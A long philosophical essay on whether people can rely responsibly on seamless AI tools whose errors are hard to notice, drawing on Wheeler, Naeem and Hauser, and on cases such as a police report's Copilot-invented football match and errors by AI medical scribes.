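# Relying responsibly on AI systems whose errors are hard to see

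## Tools that drop out of attention, and errors their users cannot see

People form many of their beliefs with the help of instruments, and with practice they stop paying attention to the instruments. A driver learns the car's speed from the dial without thinking about the dial. People now use artificial intelligence in this way in medicine, police work and everyday research, where it may supply a finished sentence or a judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether this habit is safe. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, advises against designing smart technology to vanish from its user's attention. Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, answer that people can use AI in this way responsibly, provided they would notice when something goes wrong. Hidden errors are hard cases for both sides, because they are wrong outputs that users cannot tell from correct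 ones, given what they know and see at the time.

A false statement from an AI tool reached a public body in England in October 2025. On 16 October, after a briefing from West Midlands Police, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on the safety of large public events, advised that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should receive no tickets for a match against Aston Villa. The group's chair then asked the force to put its evidence in writing so that the group could reconsider. In its report of 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, in the Europa Conference League. No such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector, Cooke (2026), told the Home Secretary that one person interviewed by the police inspectorate had said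 the statement came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

The wording gave no sign of the error, because the sentence named two real clubs, a real competition and an exact date, like any other line from a fixture list. The error's origin was also hard to see. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs on 6 January 2026 "We do not use AI" and attributed the mistake to a Google search. Soon afterwards he apologised in a letter, quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament after admitting a major and controversial policy*, and explained that he had only just learned of Copilot's role. Cooke also found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure, so the force never properly validated it.

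Copilot should not be blamed for the ban, because the group had already advised the ban eight days before the report. Cooke, whose views are preliminary, thinks confirmation bias shaped the force's case. He lists seven other inaccuracies in the same document and traces none of them to AI. The police watchdog, the IOPC, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford and four others. One of them, a staff member, is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has made no findings yet. But the invented match illustrates a general problem. One person formed a belief with an AI tool, other people relied on that belief, and none of them saw a reason to stop. Can anyone rely responsibly on a tool they have stopped attending to, when some of its errors are this hard to see?

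### The hammer, the cane and the earpiece

Philosophers speak of *phenomenal transparency*, or seamless use, when someone uses a tool so fluently that they attend to the task and not to the tool. The idea comes from Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). A skilled carpenter whose work is going well is consciously aware of the hammering, but not of the hammer as an object with a certain weight and shape. If the hammer breaks, the carpenter notices it again as a problem to solve. Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1945) gave an example from perception. A blind person who is practised with a cane notices the things at its far end and not the cane itself, much as a hearing person notices sounds and not their own ears.

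Wheeler backs these descriptions with experiments that Paul Bach-y-Rita began around 1970. Blind participants wore a camera on the head or shoulder, and the camera drove an array of small vibrators on the back, abdomen or thigh. After a short time, those who could steer the camera or move their own bodies could judge the number, size and position of objects and reach for them. They also usually stopped feeling the vibrations. Some could recover the feeling with deliberate effort, but they then lost their experience of the objects.

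Writers on AI often use "transparency" in a second sense, to mean how well people can understand how a system produces its outputs. *Explainability* is a less confusing word for this. Wheeler points out that a device can have either property without the other. A carpenter may fully understand a hammer but be unable to use it seamlessly because its head is loose. A person may effortlessly read text on a head-mounted display even though nobody, including the engineers, can explain how the neural network behind it produced that text. Ease of use is therefore no evidence that the user, or anyone else, knows when the system goes wrong.

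Naeem and Hauser develop their position with an imaginary device, EarSpeak, a wearable computer-vision system whose AI names the objects in front of the wearer through an earpiece and can describe whole scenes. Saira, who is blind, has worn one for a year. In the first days its descriptions confused her, and she had to pause to work out what the scene looked like. She no longer notices them. If asked how she knows there is a door ahead, she would say she is simply aware of it.

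Whether a real EarSpeak could become seamless is uncertain. Naeem and Hauser concede that nobody knows how far understanding speech depends on attention to its source, and they suggest that a device that works through touch could replace EarSpeak in the argument. Wheeler similarly thinks that users are much more likely to stay aware of an assistant they converse with than of information projected into their field of view. Chatbots may therefore drop out of attention less readily than a hammer or a cane.

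People can also stop checking a tool without having the carpenter's skill. AI scribes, for example, listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's note. Ynet's *הרופאה נתנה ל-AI לסכם את הביקור* reports that 40% of respondents to an online survey by Australia's college of general practitioners in November 2025 used one regularly, compared with 22% in August 2024. The head of an Australian health consumers' organisation told reporters she feared that doctors would read every note carefully at first, then gradually come to skim them on the assumption that the software gets things right. Skimming comes from carelessness rather than practised skill, but in both cases the user isn't examining the tool when it fails.

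### Whose error it is

Some philosophers defend *extended cognition*, the thesis that a tool outside the body can literally be part of a person's thinking. The best-known example is Otto, who keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as automatically as other people consult their memories. Defenders of the thesis say Otto knows where the Museum of Modern Art is before he opens the notebook. On the rival view, *embedded cognition*, Otto's thinking happens inside him and the notebook only helps. Wheeler illustrates the difference with a mobile phone. If the phone is part of its owner's memory, losing it is like losing some neurons, but if it only supports that memory, the loss may be distressing but leaves the owner's mind intact.

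The choice between the extended and embedded views affects whose mistake it is when an AI tool is wrong. Suppose a wearable assistant classifies the people its user meets and gets some wrong. On the extended view, Wheeler argues, those classifications would be among the user's unconscious beliefs, and other people could presumably judge the user for them as they would for any other unconscious belief. The tool's errors would then be the user's own. On the embedded view, the user has received bad information from outside, and critics can ask only whether the user should have trusted it.

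Wheeler starts from the idea that a tool must be seamless in use to count as part of someone's mind. In *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, Smart, Andrada and Clowes deny that seamlessness is either necessary or sufficient. One of their arguments concerns what makes something a component of a mechanism rather than an outside influence on it. Scientists and engineers settle such questions about stars and car engines without asking what anyone experiences, and Smart and colleagues see no reason why minds should need a special test. A defender of the test could reply that experience belongs to minds in a way that it does not belong to engines. We can discuss responsible use without settling this dispute, because a tool's unnoticed error leaves the user with a false belief they may act on, whether or not the tool is part of their mind. Naeem and Hauser also observe that their case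 for seamless use holds whether or not a tool must be seamless to be part of the mind.

### Reliable processes and reasons for doubt

A person can form mostly true beliefs while using a faulty device. Naeem and Hauser show this with Amna, who buys an early EarSpeak that cannot detect doors. It stays silent when a closed door is in the way, so its users keep walking into doors. At first Amna has to watch for every silence, which makes seamless use impossible. She then adopts a rule of believing EarSpeak when it names an object and inferring nothing when it is silent. In time she follows the rule without effort, and her use becomes seamless.

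Amna's *belief-forming process* has improved, although EarSpeak has not. The term covers everything about how a person arrives at a belief, including how they use a tool. A process is *reliable* if it yields far more true beliefs than false ones. It can be unreliable even when the tool is sound, for instance when people ask the tool questions its makers never meant it to answer. The definition doesn't specify how many more true beliefs are needed, and it counts every false belief equally. A process that is nearly always right about patients' addresses but occasionally wrong about their drugs could therefore count as reliable and still do serious harm.

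Epistemologists call a reason to give up a belief a *defeater*. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think that the belief is false. A full list of Maccabi's past matches, with none against West Ham, would have rebutted the statement in the police report. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to distrust the source of the belief, without showing that the belief is false. A reader who learned that the statement came from an AI assistant prone to inventing facts would have had reason to check it. By his own account, Guildford had no undercutting defeater of this kind, because he thought the source was Google.

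Some undercutting defeaters help more than others. A doctor who knows only that scribes sometimes make mistakes has the same reason to doubt every line of a note and cannot tell which line is wrong. The error stays hidden until the doctor has a reason to doubt that particular line. Naeem and Hauser's condition for responsible use, epistemic integration, concerns whether the user gets such reasons when the process stops being reliable.

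### What hides an error

Some errors are hard to see because they are rare. Naeem and Hauser imagine that EarSpeak develops a fault and misses one table in a hundred. Saira may cross many rooms before she walks into a table it missed, and she can learn little about the cause from one collision. Her beliefs about tables are still almost all true, so the process counts as reliable even though it produces errors she cannot see.

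Other errors look small on the page. TVN24's *Miało pomagać, jest zagrożeniem. AI wprowadza w błąd lekarzy* reports that Ontario's auditor general tested 20 AI scribes on simulated consultations, and 12 of them recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes also getting drugs and diagnoses wrong in England's health service. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, adds that none of the 27 products in use is regulated as a medical device. A wrong drug may matter enormously to the patient, but in the record it is one plausible word in an otherwise accurate paragraph. Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no suspicious word for a reader to notice. In the Ontario tests, 17 of the 20 scribes left out key details about the patient's mental health.

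A user may also know that a tool fails but be unable to work out when. EarSpeak might go wrong because of random fluctuations in some component, or only when several conditions coincide. Amna could discount EarSpeak's silences because all its failures took that form, but that solution would be useless against these faults, and she would have no other rule to follow.

Other errors are hidden because the user lacks the knowledge to catch them, so the same error can be obvious to one reader and invisible to another. A doctor who has just seen a patient can check the scribe's note against their own memory of the conversation, but a colleague who opens the record a year later cannot. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) describes safety researchers' worry that busy clinicians will let errors through and that later doctors will rely on them.

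Finally, the consequences may fall on someone other than the user. Saira learns of some of EarSpeak's errors because she bumps into the tables it misses. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a urologist in Australia who had no such feedback. A patient had agreed to AI transcription of her appointment, and a letter from the practice to her family doctor falsely stated that she took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms. The patient found the claim when she read the letter. Ynet adds that she was receiving compensation for a work injury and feared that a mention of illegal drugs would affect it. The urologist apologised and corrected the record. She suspected that the error came from dictation or transcription but could not confirm this, so the scribe's role is likely but unproven. If the patient had not read the letter, the urologist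 might never have learned of the mistake.

This last kind of error also weakens a common reassurance. Ontario officials point out that doctors must review every AI-written note and that they know of no patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians who use scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. The reviews may be working, but officials would also know of no harm if some patients had been harmed and nobody had traced it to a note.

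Some failures are easier to notice. When a calculator flickers or displays nothing, even a person who cannot do the sum knows not to trust it. Some AI errors are almost as obvious. The blog post *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?* describes an AI-generated summary in a London patient's file that named as its source a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City", an address that would make most readers suspicious. The same summary contained a false diagnosis of Type 2 diabetes, which did not look odd, and the patient, who had actually had tonsillitis, received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. According to the health service, a member of staff had noticed problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version.

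## The case against designing AI for seamless use

User interface designers have often considered it a sign of good design when people stop noticing a tool as they use it. An influential book on web design is titled *Don't Make Me Think*, and the philosopher Alva Noë remarks that if you even notice a doorknob, it may be badly designed. Wheeler accepts this idea for doorknobs but objects to it for some tools that contain AI, because people who have stopped noticing such a tool may also fail to notice that it categorizes things differently than they do.

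### Images that fool a network

Wheeler's argument starts from deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples to sort things into categories. He cites an experiment that Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013, using a network that had learned to tell pictures of cars from other pictures. The researchers altered some of the car pictures so slightly that a person could see no difference, but the network no longer classed them as showing cars. Designers can add such pictures, called *adversarial examples*, to the network's training set, but Wheeler thinks others would probably survive the retraining. He compares the repair to flattening a lump under a carpet, only for it to come up somewhere else. He worries that these networks learn categories that differ from those of the people who use them.

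The experiment shows only that a network can get familiar pictures right without sorting them as people do. It doesn't show how often the difference would matter in a supermarket or on a road. Szegedy and colleagues made their pictures to fool the network, and Naeem and Hauser point out that a system with this weakness may still be reliable on the things its users usually encounter. The errors in the experiment are also easy to see, because anyone who looks at the altered picture sees a car. Wheeler therefore needs another premise to explain why users would miss such errors.

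### What fluent use can hide

Wheeler argues that people could stop noticing even a tool that does some of their thinking. One of his examples is North Sense, a small device that attaches to the chest with piercings and vibrates when the wearer faces magnetic north. Liviu Babitz, of the company that makes it, reported that after several weeks he sometimes didn't feel the vibrations even though the device was working.

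This is one man's report about his own product, and a vibration is much simpler than a judgement. Wheeler takes up the second difficulty in a later paper, *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, written by 2021 and published in French in 2023. He argues that people are unaware of much of the categorising and inferring their own brains do, so a process can be sophisticated without anyone noticing it. A critic could object that people have to look at or listen to a device, unlike their own brains. Wheeler answers that carpenters have to hold their hammers and still stop noticing them. He claims only that smart tools might become seamless, which is enough to make the danger worth discussing.

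The danger is easiest to see with a wearable assistant. James Kozloski of IBM has patented a design for one that would monitor its owner, learn the patterns of their life and supply the information they need at the moment. Wheeler imagines a similar assistant in which a neural network classifies the owner's situation and shows the result on a head-mounted display. Some odd classifications would be jarring enough for the owner to catch in time. Wheeler thinks it just as likely that the owner would miss subtler changes, such as changes in how they classify other people, until it was too late to correct them. He offers no measurements to support this estimate, and the part of his argument about actual harm depends entirely on it.

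Wheeler's further step from extended cognition to judging the owner for the assistant's classifications is less secure than it looks. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) imagine a taxi driver who could hardly find her way without a navigation app. She always has it running and doesn't question its instructions when everything seems to go well. They argue that what she can do depends on the app whether it is part of her thinking or an outside aid, and that her responsibility depends on whether she is in control of what she does. They also accept the usual view that inadvertence and honest mistakes can excuse people. An owner might therefore escape blame for a false belief that was fully their own, or deserve blame for trusting a device that was not part of their mind.

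*Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) holds researchers to a stricter standard. It argues that those who hand intellectual work to AI enhancements remain just as responsible for mistakes in what they publish, although the designers may sometimes share the responsibility. This view also concerns what people owe others when they report their findings, and it doesn't depend on whether those enhancements are part of the mind.

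In his restatement, Wheeler drops the step about extended minds. His example is the iCart, a real supermarket trolley with a display in its handle that sorted products into three health categories and changed what shoppers bought. He imagines a version in which a neural network has learned the categories and a simple colour code shows the result. A practised shopper would respond to the colours without thinking. If the network sorted some snacks wrongly, the shopper would take them home believing they were healthy. Wheeler admits that this example isn't frightening, but he notes that people already use AI alongside their own judgement in cases with much higher moral stakes.

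### Music and muzak

Some defenders of extended cognition recommend what worries Wheeler. In *New humans?*, Carter, Clark and Palermos (2018) write that tools that extend the mind should, in normal operation, "by-pass the epistemic gatekeepers of deliberate, conscious, slow, careful, agentive attention". They compare the best of these tools to guests who can join a party without repeatedly showing their invitations at the door.

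Designing AI for seamless use makes sense if a tool has to work like a biological faculty to be part of the mind. In the extended-mind thought experiment, Otto relies on his notebook as other people rely on memory. Clark argues in *What ‘Extended Me’ Knows* that the more Otto thinks about whether his notebook is reliable, the less it resembles memory, because people do not usually inspect their memories before using them. The tool that best fits the mind is therefore also the one its user is least likely to examine. Clark hopes to escape this dilemma through checks that work without conscious attention.

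Wheeler suggests that designers should perhaps avoid making smart devices seamless when those devices may classify the world in ways that differ harmfully from our own. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a tool must be seamless to extend the mind, so designers who followed this advice would also be choosing not to design extended minds. Seamless design may still be best, he says, for devices that carry no such risk, especially ones without AI.

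As an alternative to seamless design, Wheeler considers a proposal by the architect Usman Haque, who wants people to hold a kind of conversation with computerised buildings so that they can compare their own conception of a space with the machine's. Wheeler suspects that this goes too far, because people do not normally want misunderstandings and arguments with their technology. He looks for a middle ground and draws an analogy with the Muzak corporation, which piped specially flattened arrangements of popular tunes into American workplaces. One of its executives described the product as music to be heard but not listened to. Wheeler's slogan is that smart technology should be "music not muzak", meaning that it should attract its user's attention without interrupting their skilled activity, as road signs and a map app's spoken directions do. The user can then check whether the tool's verdicts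 agree with their own.

Wheeler later calls this target the "sweet spot" between transparency and intrusion, and admits it is "speculative and under-specified". His best evidence that designers can reach it is a clip-on device for shopping trolleys that Kalnikaitė and colleagues built in 2013. When a shopper scanned a product, a row of lights showed how far the food had travelled and whether it was organic. A simple face showed how the shopper's choices compared with a norm such as other people's behaviour. Shoppers said the device did not disturb their shopping, although it slowed them down. When the face was neutral or unhappy, they looked up the mileage of more alternatives. Wheeler takes the slowing down as a sign that they were able to assess the device critically.

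But the shoppers were comparing products, not checking the device. They would have had no way to tell if the lights showed the wrong distance, since hardly anyone knows how far a tin of tomatoes has travelled. Wheeler's example of the road sign has the same limit. If a sign to Edinburgh Castle points the wrong way, a driver who knows the city may notice, but a visitor will follow it. A noticeable tool helps people who already have a view of their own to compare with its output. It would help with the altered car pictures, which anyone can recognise, but would do little about errors that users lack the knowledge to catch. The mislabelled snacks may well be errors of this kind, even for a shopper who studies the colour code.

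Wheeler also sees practical obstacles. Seamless design suits many tasks well, and neural networks outperform human experts in many fields, so he expects calls for more intrusive interfaces to have little effect. Designers also can't easily show users a network's reasoning, because in many cases nobody can explain why it classifies things as it does. He leaves it to designers to find out how much interruption a task allows. Experiments on interfaces that interrupt their users provide more direct evidence on this than his analogy does.

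### Tools that people send back

Naeem and Hauser think that much of the danger would never arise, because people rarely use unreliable tools seamlessly. In the simplest version of their story, Amna is so annoyed at having to watch for closed doors whenever EarSpeak is silent that she returns it. They conclude that people will use such a tool attentively or not at all. If only seamless tools can extend the mind, then the errors of such a tool would not become part of the user's thinking.

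The reply works for Amna because her device fails often and she feels every failure. Neither is true of the shopper with the imaginary iCart, who eats the wrong snacks and never finds out. The reply also doesn't work for the fault that misses one table in a hundred. A wearer who passes ten tables a day would go ten days, on average, between misses, with nine or ten new reasons each day to trust the device. Better tools may make this problem worse, because as obvious failures disappear, users have less reason to keep watching, and the errors that remain are the ones they are least likely to catch.

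Naeem and Hauser concede that this reply does not cover rare, subtle or random failures. As a precaution, they recommend that designers keep an AI tool noticeable to its user if it is prone to enough subtle errors. Wheeler proposes the same for a larger set of tools, chosen by the kind of AI they contain rather than by the errors they make. Naeem and Hauser's rule avoids needlessly interrupting people who use good tools, but it is harder to apply because somebody first has to discover that a tool makes many subtle errors. Users are badly placed to do this, so the work would fall to developers or outside testers who can compare the tool's outputs with the right answers.

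Naeem and Hauser also answer the worry about adversarial examples. If a vision device reported a panda on an ordinary city street, its wearer would doubt it at once. They admit that road signs are a harder case, because small changes can make an AI system read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. Drivers expect both kinds of sign at a junction, so they would have no reason to suspect the false reading. Naeem and Hauser reply that a process can remain reliable despite such errors if they are rare, and that laws against tampering with signs can keep them rare. This defends the driver against a charge of irresponsibility, but it doesn't make a junction with an altered sign any safer, and Wheeler was worried about harm as well as blame.

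### Whether a noticed tool stays outside the mind

Wheeler wants a tool to be noticeable so that its users can check its verdicts and so that those verdicts stay outside their minds. Philosophers have challenged the second aim by questioning whether seamless use has anything to do with where the mind ends.

On the view that Wheeler explores, minds grow and shrink as people stop noticing their tools and start noticing them again. Smart and colleagues test this with someone whose pen breaks while they are doing long multiplication on paper. The pen stops being part of the calculation because it can no longer write, and the person's noticing it is only a result of that. They also imagine an Otto who behaves exactly as before but has no experiences at all. People would still explain his trips to the museum by saying that he knew where it was, so it seems to make no difference whether his notebook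 feels transparent to him. Researchers have also seriously discussed extended cognition in spiders and slime moulds, whose experiences, if they have any, we cannot access.

In *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, Hauser and Naeem defend the older view that only seamless tools can extend the mind, but they change what seamlessness requires. They argue that people can attend to a tool and still use it seamlessly, as long as they don't need to think about the tool's own properties to complete their task. Their clearest case is a blind person who has mastered a camera that turns images into touch on the forehead. In front of a mirror, this person uses the device to perceive the device itself. Similarly, a scientist who watches her own brain activity on a monitor is still thinking with the brain she is looking at.

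Hauser and Naeem have more trouble with Tetris, in which players turn falling blocks partly to find out whether they would fit. Many philosophers count this as extended thinking, yet the players are plainly looking at the blocks. They suggest that two processes are going on. Players attend to a block to put it in place, but may not need to attend to it to learn how it would look when turned. Hauser and Naeem acknowledge that only further experiments could support this.

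Although the two accounts disagree about the mind, both imply that Wheeler cannot count on "music" to stop an AI's errors from becoming the user's own. If Smart and colleagues are right, making an assistant noticeable does nothing in itself to keep its classifications out of the owner's mind. If Hauser and Naeem are right, it keeps them out only when the owner has to think about the assistant in order to use it. A tool that people notice but do not have to puzzle over, like a road sign, might still be transparent in their sense and so could still extend the mind.

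His other aim still makes sense on both accounts. People can check a tool they notice, whatever its relation to their minds, and Hauser and Naeem's account suggests they could do so without giving up fluent use. But noticing the tool may achieve little. Someone who sees the device on their own forehead in the mirror learns nothing about whether the chair the device shows them is really there.

### Reading what a chatbot writes

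Wheeler's main examples are displays and wearables. He would probably not regard a chatbot as seamless, because people ask for its text and then read it. In his restatement, Wheeler discusses a study by Reicherts and Rogers (2020) of Tableau, a program that lets non-experts turn complex data into charts in a few clicks. The researchers added a conversational guide that prompted users to think about which chart to choose. Users believed the guide was automatic, but a hidden person operated it. Wheeler considers the guide intrusive and suggests that it helps people because it interrupts their smooth clicking.

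A chatbot that only answers a question may not interrupt anyone in this way. By Hauser and Naeem's test, the same conversation could be seamless at some points and not at others. People who reword a request to get a better answer are thinking about how the chatbot behaves. When they read the answer, they may think only about its subject, much as newspaper readers think about the news and not the print. Hauser and Naeem's examples do not settle whether people read chatbot answers this way, so experiments are needed to find out.

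Uncritical acceptance can do the same damage even when the tool is clearly visible. Naeem and Hauser describe Faiza, who asks a GPT system how creatures in the deep sea get their energy. She knows she is consulting an AI and may read its answer carefully, but unless she is an expert, she generally cannot tell whether it is credible. The person who used Copilot to search for Maccabi's last match in the UK presumably also knew what tool they were using. Making the tool more noticeable would not have given either of them a reason to doubt its answer.

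The taxi driver is an even more awkward case for Wheeler, because he uses a map app's spoken directions as one of his models of a tool that people notice and can assess. The driver Telakivi and colleagues describe may hear every instruction and question none of them while the journey seems to be going well. To catch a wrong turning, she would need some sign of the error and the ability to recognise it. Naeem and Hauser make this the test of responsible use, and they accept that a user could pass it without paying any attention to the tool until it fails.

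## When reliance on a tool counts as responsible: epistemic integration

The idea that a responsible user would notice a failing tool comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. It began as a fix for a simpler theory, *process reliabilism*, which holds that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. The believer need not know why the process is reliable, or even believe that it is. The theory is attractive because hardly anyone can prove that their own senses and memory are trustworthy. Palermos, in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, connects this with David Hume's problem of induction. People predict the future from the past, but any argument that the future will resemble the past already assumes that it will. If knowledge required such an argument, nobody would know that the sun will rise tomorrow. Palermos agrees that knowledge does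 not require one, but he uses three odd cases to argue that reliability alone is not enough.

### Reliable for the wrong reasons

Hercules forms his beliefs about the weather by tossing a coin. If it lands heads he believes it is sunny, if it lands tails he believes it is cloudy, and if it balances on its edge he believes it is raining. Zeus wants to spare him embarrassment, so he watches each toss and changes the weather to match. Hercules is never wrong, yet it seems absurd to say he knows what the weather is like. His beliefs don't respond to the weather, so if Zeus were distracted one day, Hercules would toss his coin as usual and start getting the weather wrong. He lacks an ability to detect the weather, such as by looking at the sky.

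In a case from the philosopher John Greco, a person has a rare brain lesion that reliably causes them to believe that they have a brain lesion. The whole process happens inside the person's head, but without a scan or symptoms to support the belief, a careful person would dismiss it. The process doesn't fit with their other beliefs or with their usual ways of forming them. Palermos does not require people to understand a process before they can trust it. Many would find the neuroscience of vision bewildering, but seeing is familiar to them. Palermos thinks the lesion doesn't give the person knowledge. A reviewer of his paper insisted that it could, and Palermos replied partly by pointing out that most epistemologists share his view.

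Greco also describes a careless student who picks a method in a maths test on a whim. The method happens to be reliable, and there is nothing strange about it either, but she could just as easily have picked a wrong one. Palermos thinks she lacks a habit. A student who regularly used the method would have learned where it fails and could trust it elsewhere without a theory of why it works. Someone who opens whichever AI tool comes up first, and happens to get a good one, is in much the same position as the careless student.

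### Lacking doubts and being able to have them

Greco's solution is to assess the whole person as well as the single process. He calls a person's senses, memory and acquired habits of thought their *cognitive character*. *Belief-Forming Processes, Extended* (Palermos, 2011) quotes a passage in which Greco allows this character to include methods of inquiry that involve advanced technology. A new process becomes part of this character through integration, which Greco describes as "a function of cooperation and interaction" with the rest of the person's thinking.

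Eyesight shows what this cooperation involves. Pritchard (2018), in *Extended virtue epistemology*, points out that what people see stirs up memories, which may lead them to look again or elsewhere. When what they see conflicts with what they remember, they usually adjust, for example by finding an explanation that fits both, discounting one, or putting off the task until they have more evidence. They can do all this without an independent argument that their eyes are reliable.

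Greco gives an everyday example of the same thing. A woman sees a cat asleep on the couch and immediately believes it is there. Then she has a fleeting impression of a mouse running across the floor, and she waits for a better look before believing it. She may never have thought about how reliable her vision is under different conditions, but she shows that she is sensitive to the difference by trusting the first experience and withholding belief on the second.

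Palermos derives from this a minimal condition for justified belief. People who care about the truth may accept the beliefs an ability produces as long as they have no doubts about its reliability in the circumstances. They don't need positive reasons to trust it, because they would notice and respond if something were wrong. This would explain how people can responsibly hold the many everyday beliefs they never defend.

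A lack of doubt justifies a belief only if the believer would have had doubts had something been wrong. A silent smoke alarm is a reason to think there is no fire, unless its battery is dead. The shopper with the imaginary iCart has no doubts about the trolley's colour code, but she would have none even if the network had mislabelled half the snacks. Her confidence is therefore no evidence that the labels are right, and under Palermos's condition it doesn't justify her in believing them.

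Palermos restricts the condition to reliable processes, since otherwise a wishful thinker with no doubts would meet it. But he also suggests that the restriction is redundant, because anyone who cared about the truth would have noticed how often wishful thinking fails. That may be true of wishful thinking, but a conscientious person could use a bad AI tool for years without learning of its hidden errors, so the restriction is still needed for such tools.

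The psychology Palermos cites to support his condition has a similar limit. Studies suggest that people start to reason analytically when their thinking stops feeling easy, for example when an image is blurry or a word sounds odd. This feeling of difficulty could alert a user to a garbled chatbot answer, but it is unlikely to alert them to a false sentence that is as easy to read as a true one.

### A memory chip that nobody mentioned

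In *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, Carter and Kallestrup distinguish *metaphysical integration*, which concerns whether a tool is part of a person's thinking, from *epistemic integration*, which concerns whether the tool belongs to an ability that can give the person knowledge. Palermos had argued that the same cooperation between person and tool is enough for both. Naeem and Hauser rely on Carter and Kallestrup's distinction throughout their reply to Wheeler.

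Carter and Kallestrup's counterexample involves another Otto with Alzheimer's disease, who has a chip in his head, the Memoraid, that stores and retrieves information for him. Using it feels exactly like remembering. His family chose not to tell him about it, so surgeons implanted it while he slept, and he has never heard of such a device. The chip does for him what the notebook did for the original Otto, so anyone who counts the notebook as part of Otto's mind should count the chip too. Yet Carter and Kallestrup deny that the beliefs he gets from it are knowledge. They compare him to Mr TrueTemp, a well-known character in epistemology with a hidden device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. TrueTemp has no idea where these beliefs come from, and most epistemologists say they are not knowledge.

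Carter and Kallestrup suggest that, in order to know, the man with the chip would at least have to stop being mistaken about the source of his memories. Naeem (2020), in *Is a subpersonal epistemology possible?*, gives a different answer for a version of the same case. In her view, he lacks sensitivity to the chip's reliability, because it could malfunction just after the operation without his suspecting anything. She thinks a few months or years of use could give him that sensitivity, even if nobody ever told him about the chip.

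The two answers differ for anyone who relies on AI without knowing it, such as a doctor who reads a colleague's note and doesn't realise that an AI scribe wrote it. On Carter and Kallestrup's suggestion, the doctor's mistake about the source is itself a problem. On Naeem's, the doctor could still be using the note responsibly, provided they would notice if such notes became unreliable. In practice, knowing the source probably helps people notice this, since AI scribes and doctors may make different kinds of mistakes.

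Naeem also describes a patient whose doctors do tell him about his implant and explain that it is reliable. He can use it responsibly straight away. But Clark's conditions for a tool to be part of the mind include that its user accepts its information more or less automatically, and this patient examines the implant before trusting it. Epistemic integration therefore seems possible without metaphysical integration, although Naeem suspects the example may instead show a flaw in Clark's conditions.

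Carter and Kallestrup then give up the search for exact conditions. They argue that tools and their uses are too varied for a single list to fit them all, and propose that a tool is integrated if it meets most of a cluster of conditions. Naeem and Hauser take no position on the cluster, but they use the distinction between metaphysical and epistemic integration to restate Wheeler's worry as one about having the first without the second. The wearable assistant's classifications become part of its owner's thinking, but the owner can't tell when something is wrong with them. Wheeler would respond by keeping the assistant out of the mind, while Naeem and Hauser would rather let it in and make sure that the owner would notice its failures.

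### Two ways of learning to notice

Naeem and Hauser describe two routes to epistemic integration. On the *reflective route*, a person learns when and why their process is reliable. Naeem and Hauser imagine Saira as a computer engineer with access to EarSpeak's algorithm and training data. She follows blogs about how engineers fix faults in such systems and reads about updates and the conditions in which the device works well. She then uses it regularly until she no longer notices its voice. If it began to miss tables, she would realise something was wrong. Most users know far less than Saira, and even engineers may not know why a neural network works when it does.

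On the *non-reflective route*, a person needs no such understanding. They use the tool to form many different beliefs and use those beliefs to form others. Suppose EarSpeak reports a table to the left. The wearer puts a cup on it, remembers where the cup is, and later reaches for it. A false report could cause trouble at any of these steps. With enough connections of this kind, the person acquires what epistemologists call *counterfactual sensitivity*, meaning they would be alerted if the process became unreliable. Naeem and Hauser think the alert is a cue from the person's own thinking that interrupts their fluent use of the tool.

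The non-reflective route usually takes longer. A person who has studied a tool already has beliefs about how it works and when it fails, but someone who hasn't must learn this by using the tool often over a long period. Naeem adds that the speed of integration depends on the kind of tool. A visual aid is in use all day and affects many other beliefs, so it should integrate faster than a device that only reports the weather. By this reasoning, a chatbot that someone consults now and then on unrelated subjects would integrate slowly, if at all, because its answers have little connection to each other or to what the user does next.

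Until the process is integrated, users have little defence against the tool's errors, so Naeem and Hauser want designers to shorten this period. On the non-reflective route, though, people have to rely on a tool before they can tell when it is failing. It would be sensible to start with tasks in which mistakes do little harm and are quickly noticed. A wearer can learn about EarSpeak by using it to find a chair at home, where an error might cause a bruise, before trusting it to find the edge of a railway platform.

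Pritchard once proposed an easier, passive version of the non-reflective route. A process could become integrated simply because someone had used it for long enough and it had given them a string of true beliefs. The user would have to notice if any of those beliefs turned out to be problematic, but would not need any sensitivity to the reliability of the process. Naeem and Hauser set this version aside because it works only while the process stays reliable, and they are asking what happens when it doesn't. They add that Pritchard endorses the more active version in his later work.

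If the passive version of epistemic integration were enough, companies could make reliance on AI responsible just by building reliable systems and waiting for people to get used to them. It is also the version that users could most easily mistake for real integration, because a year of trouble-free use may feel the same whether or not they would notice a failure. And an update can change an AI system overnight, so its past record may be a poor guide to how it performs afterward.

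### Judging the process and not the tool

Both routes lead to the integration of a person's way of using a tool, and only a reliable way of using it can qualify. Some invented numbers for Amna's EarSpeak show why the reliability of the tool is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose that the device is right 98% of the time when it names an object. When it is silent, and Amna takes this to mean that nothing is there, she is right only 60% of the time. If 70% of her beliefs come from speech and 30% from silence, the share of her beliefs that are true is

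0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.866, or 86.6%.

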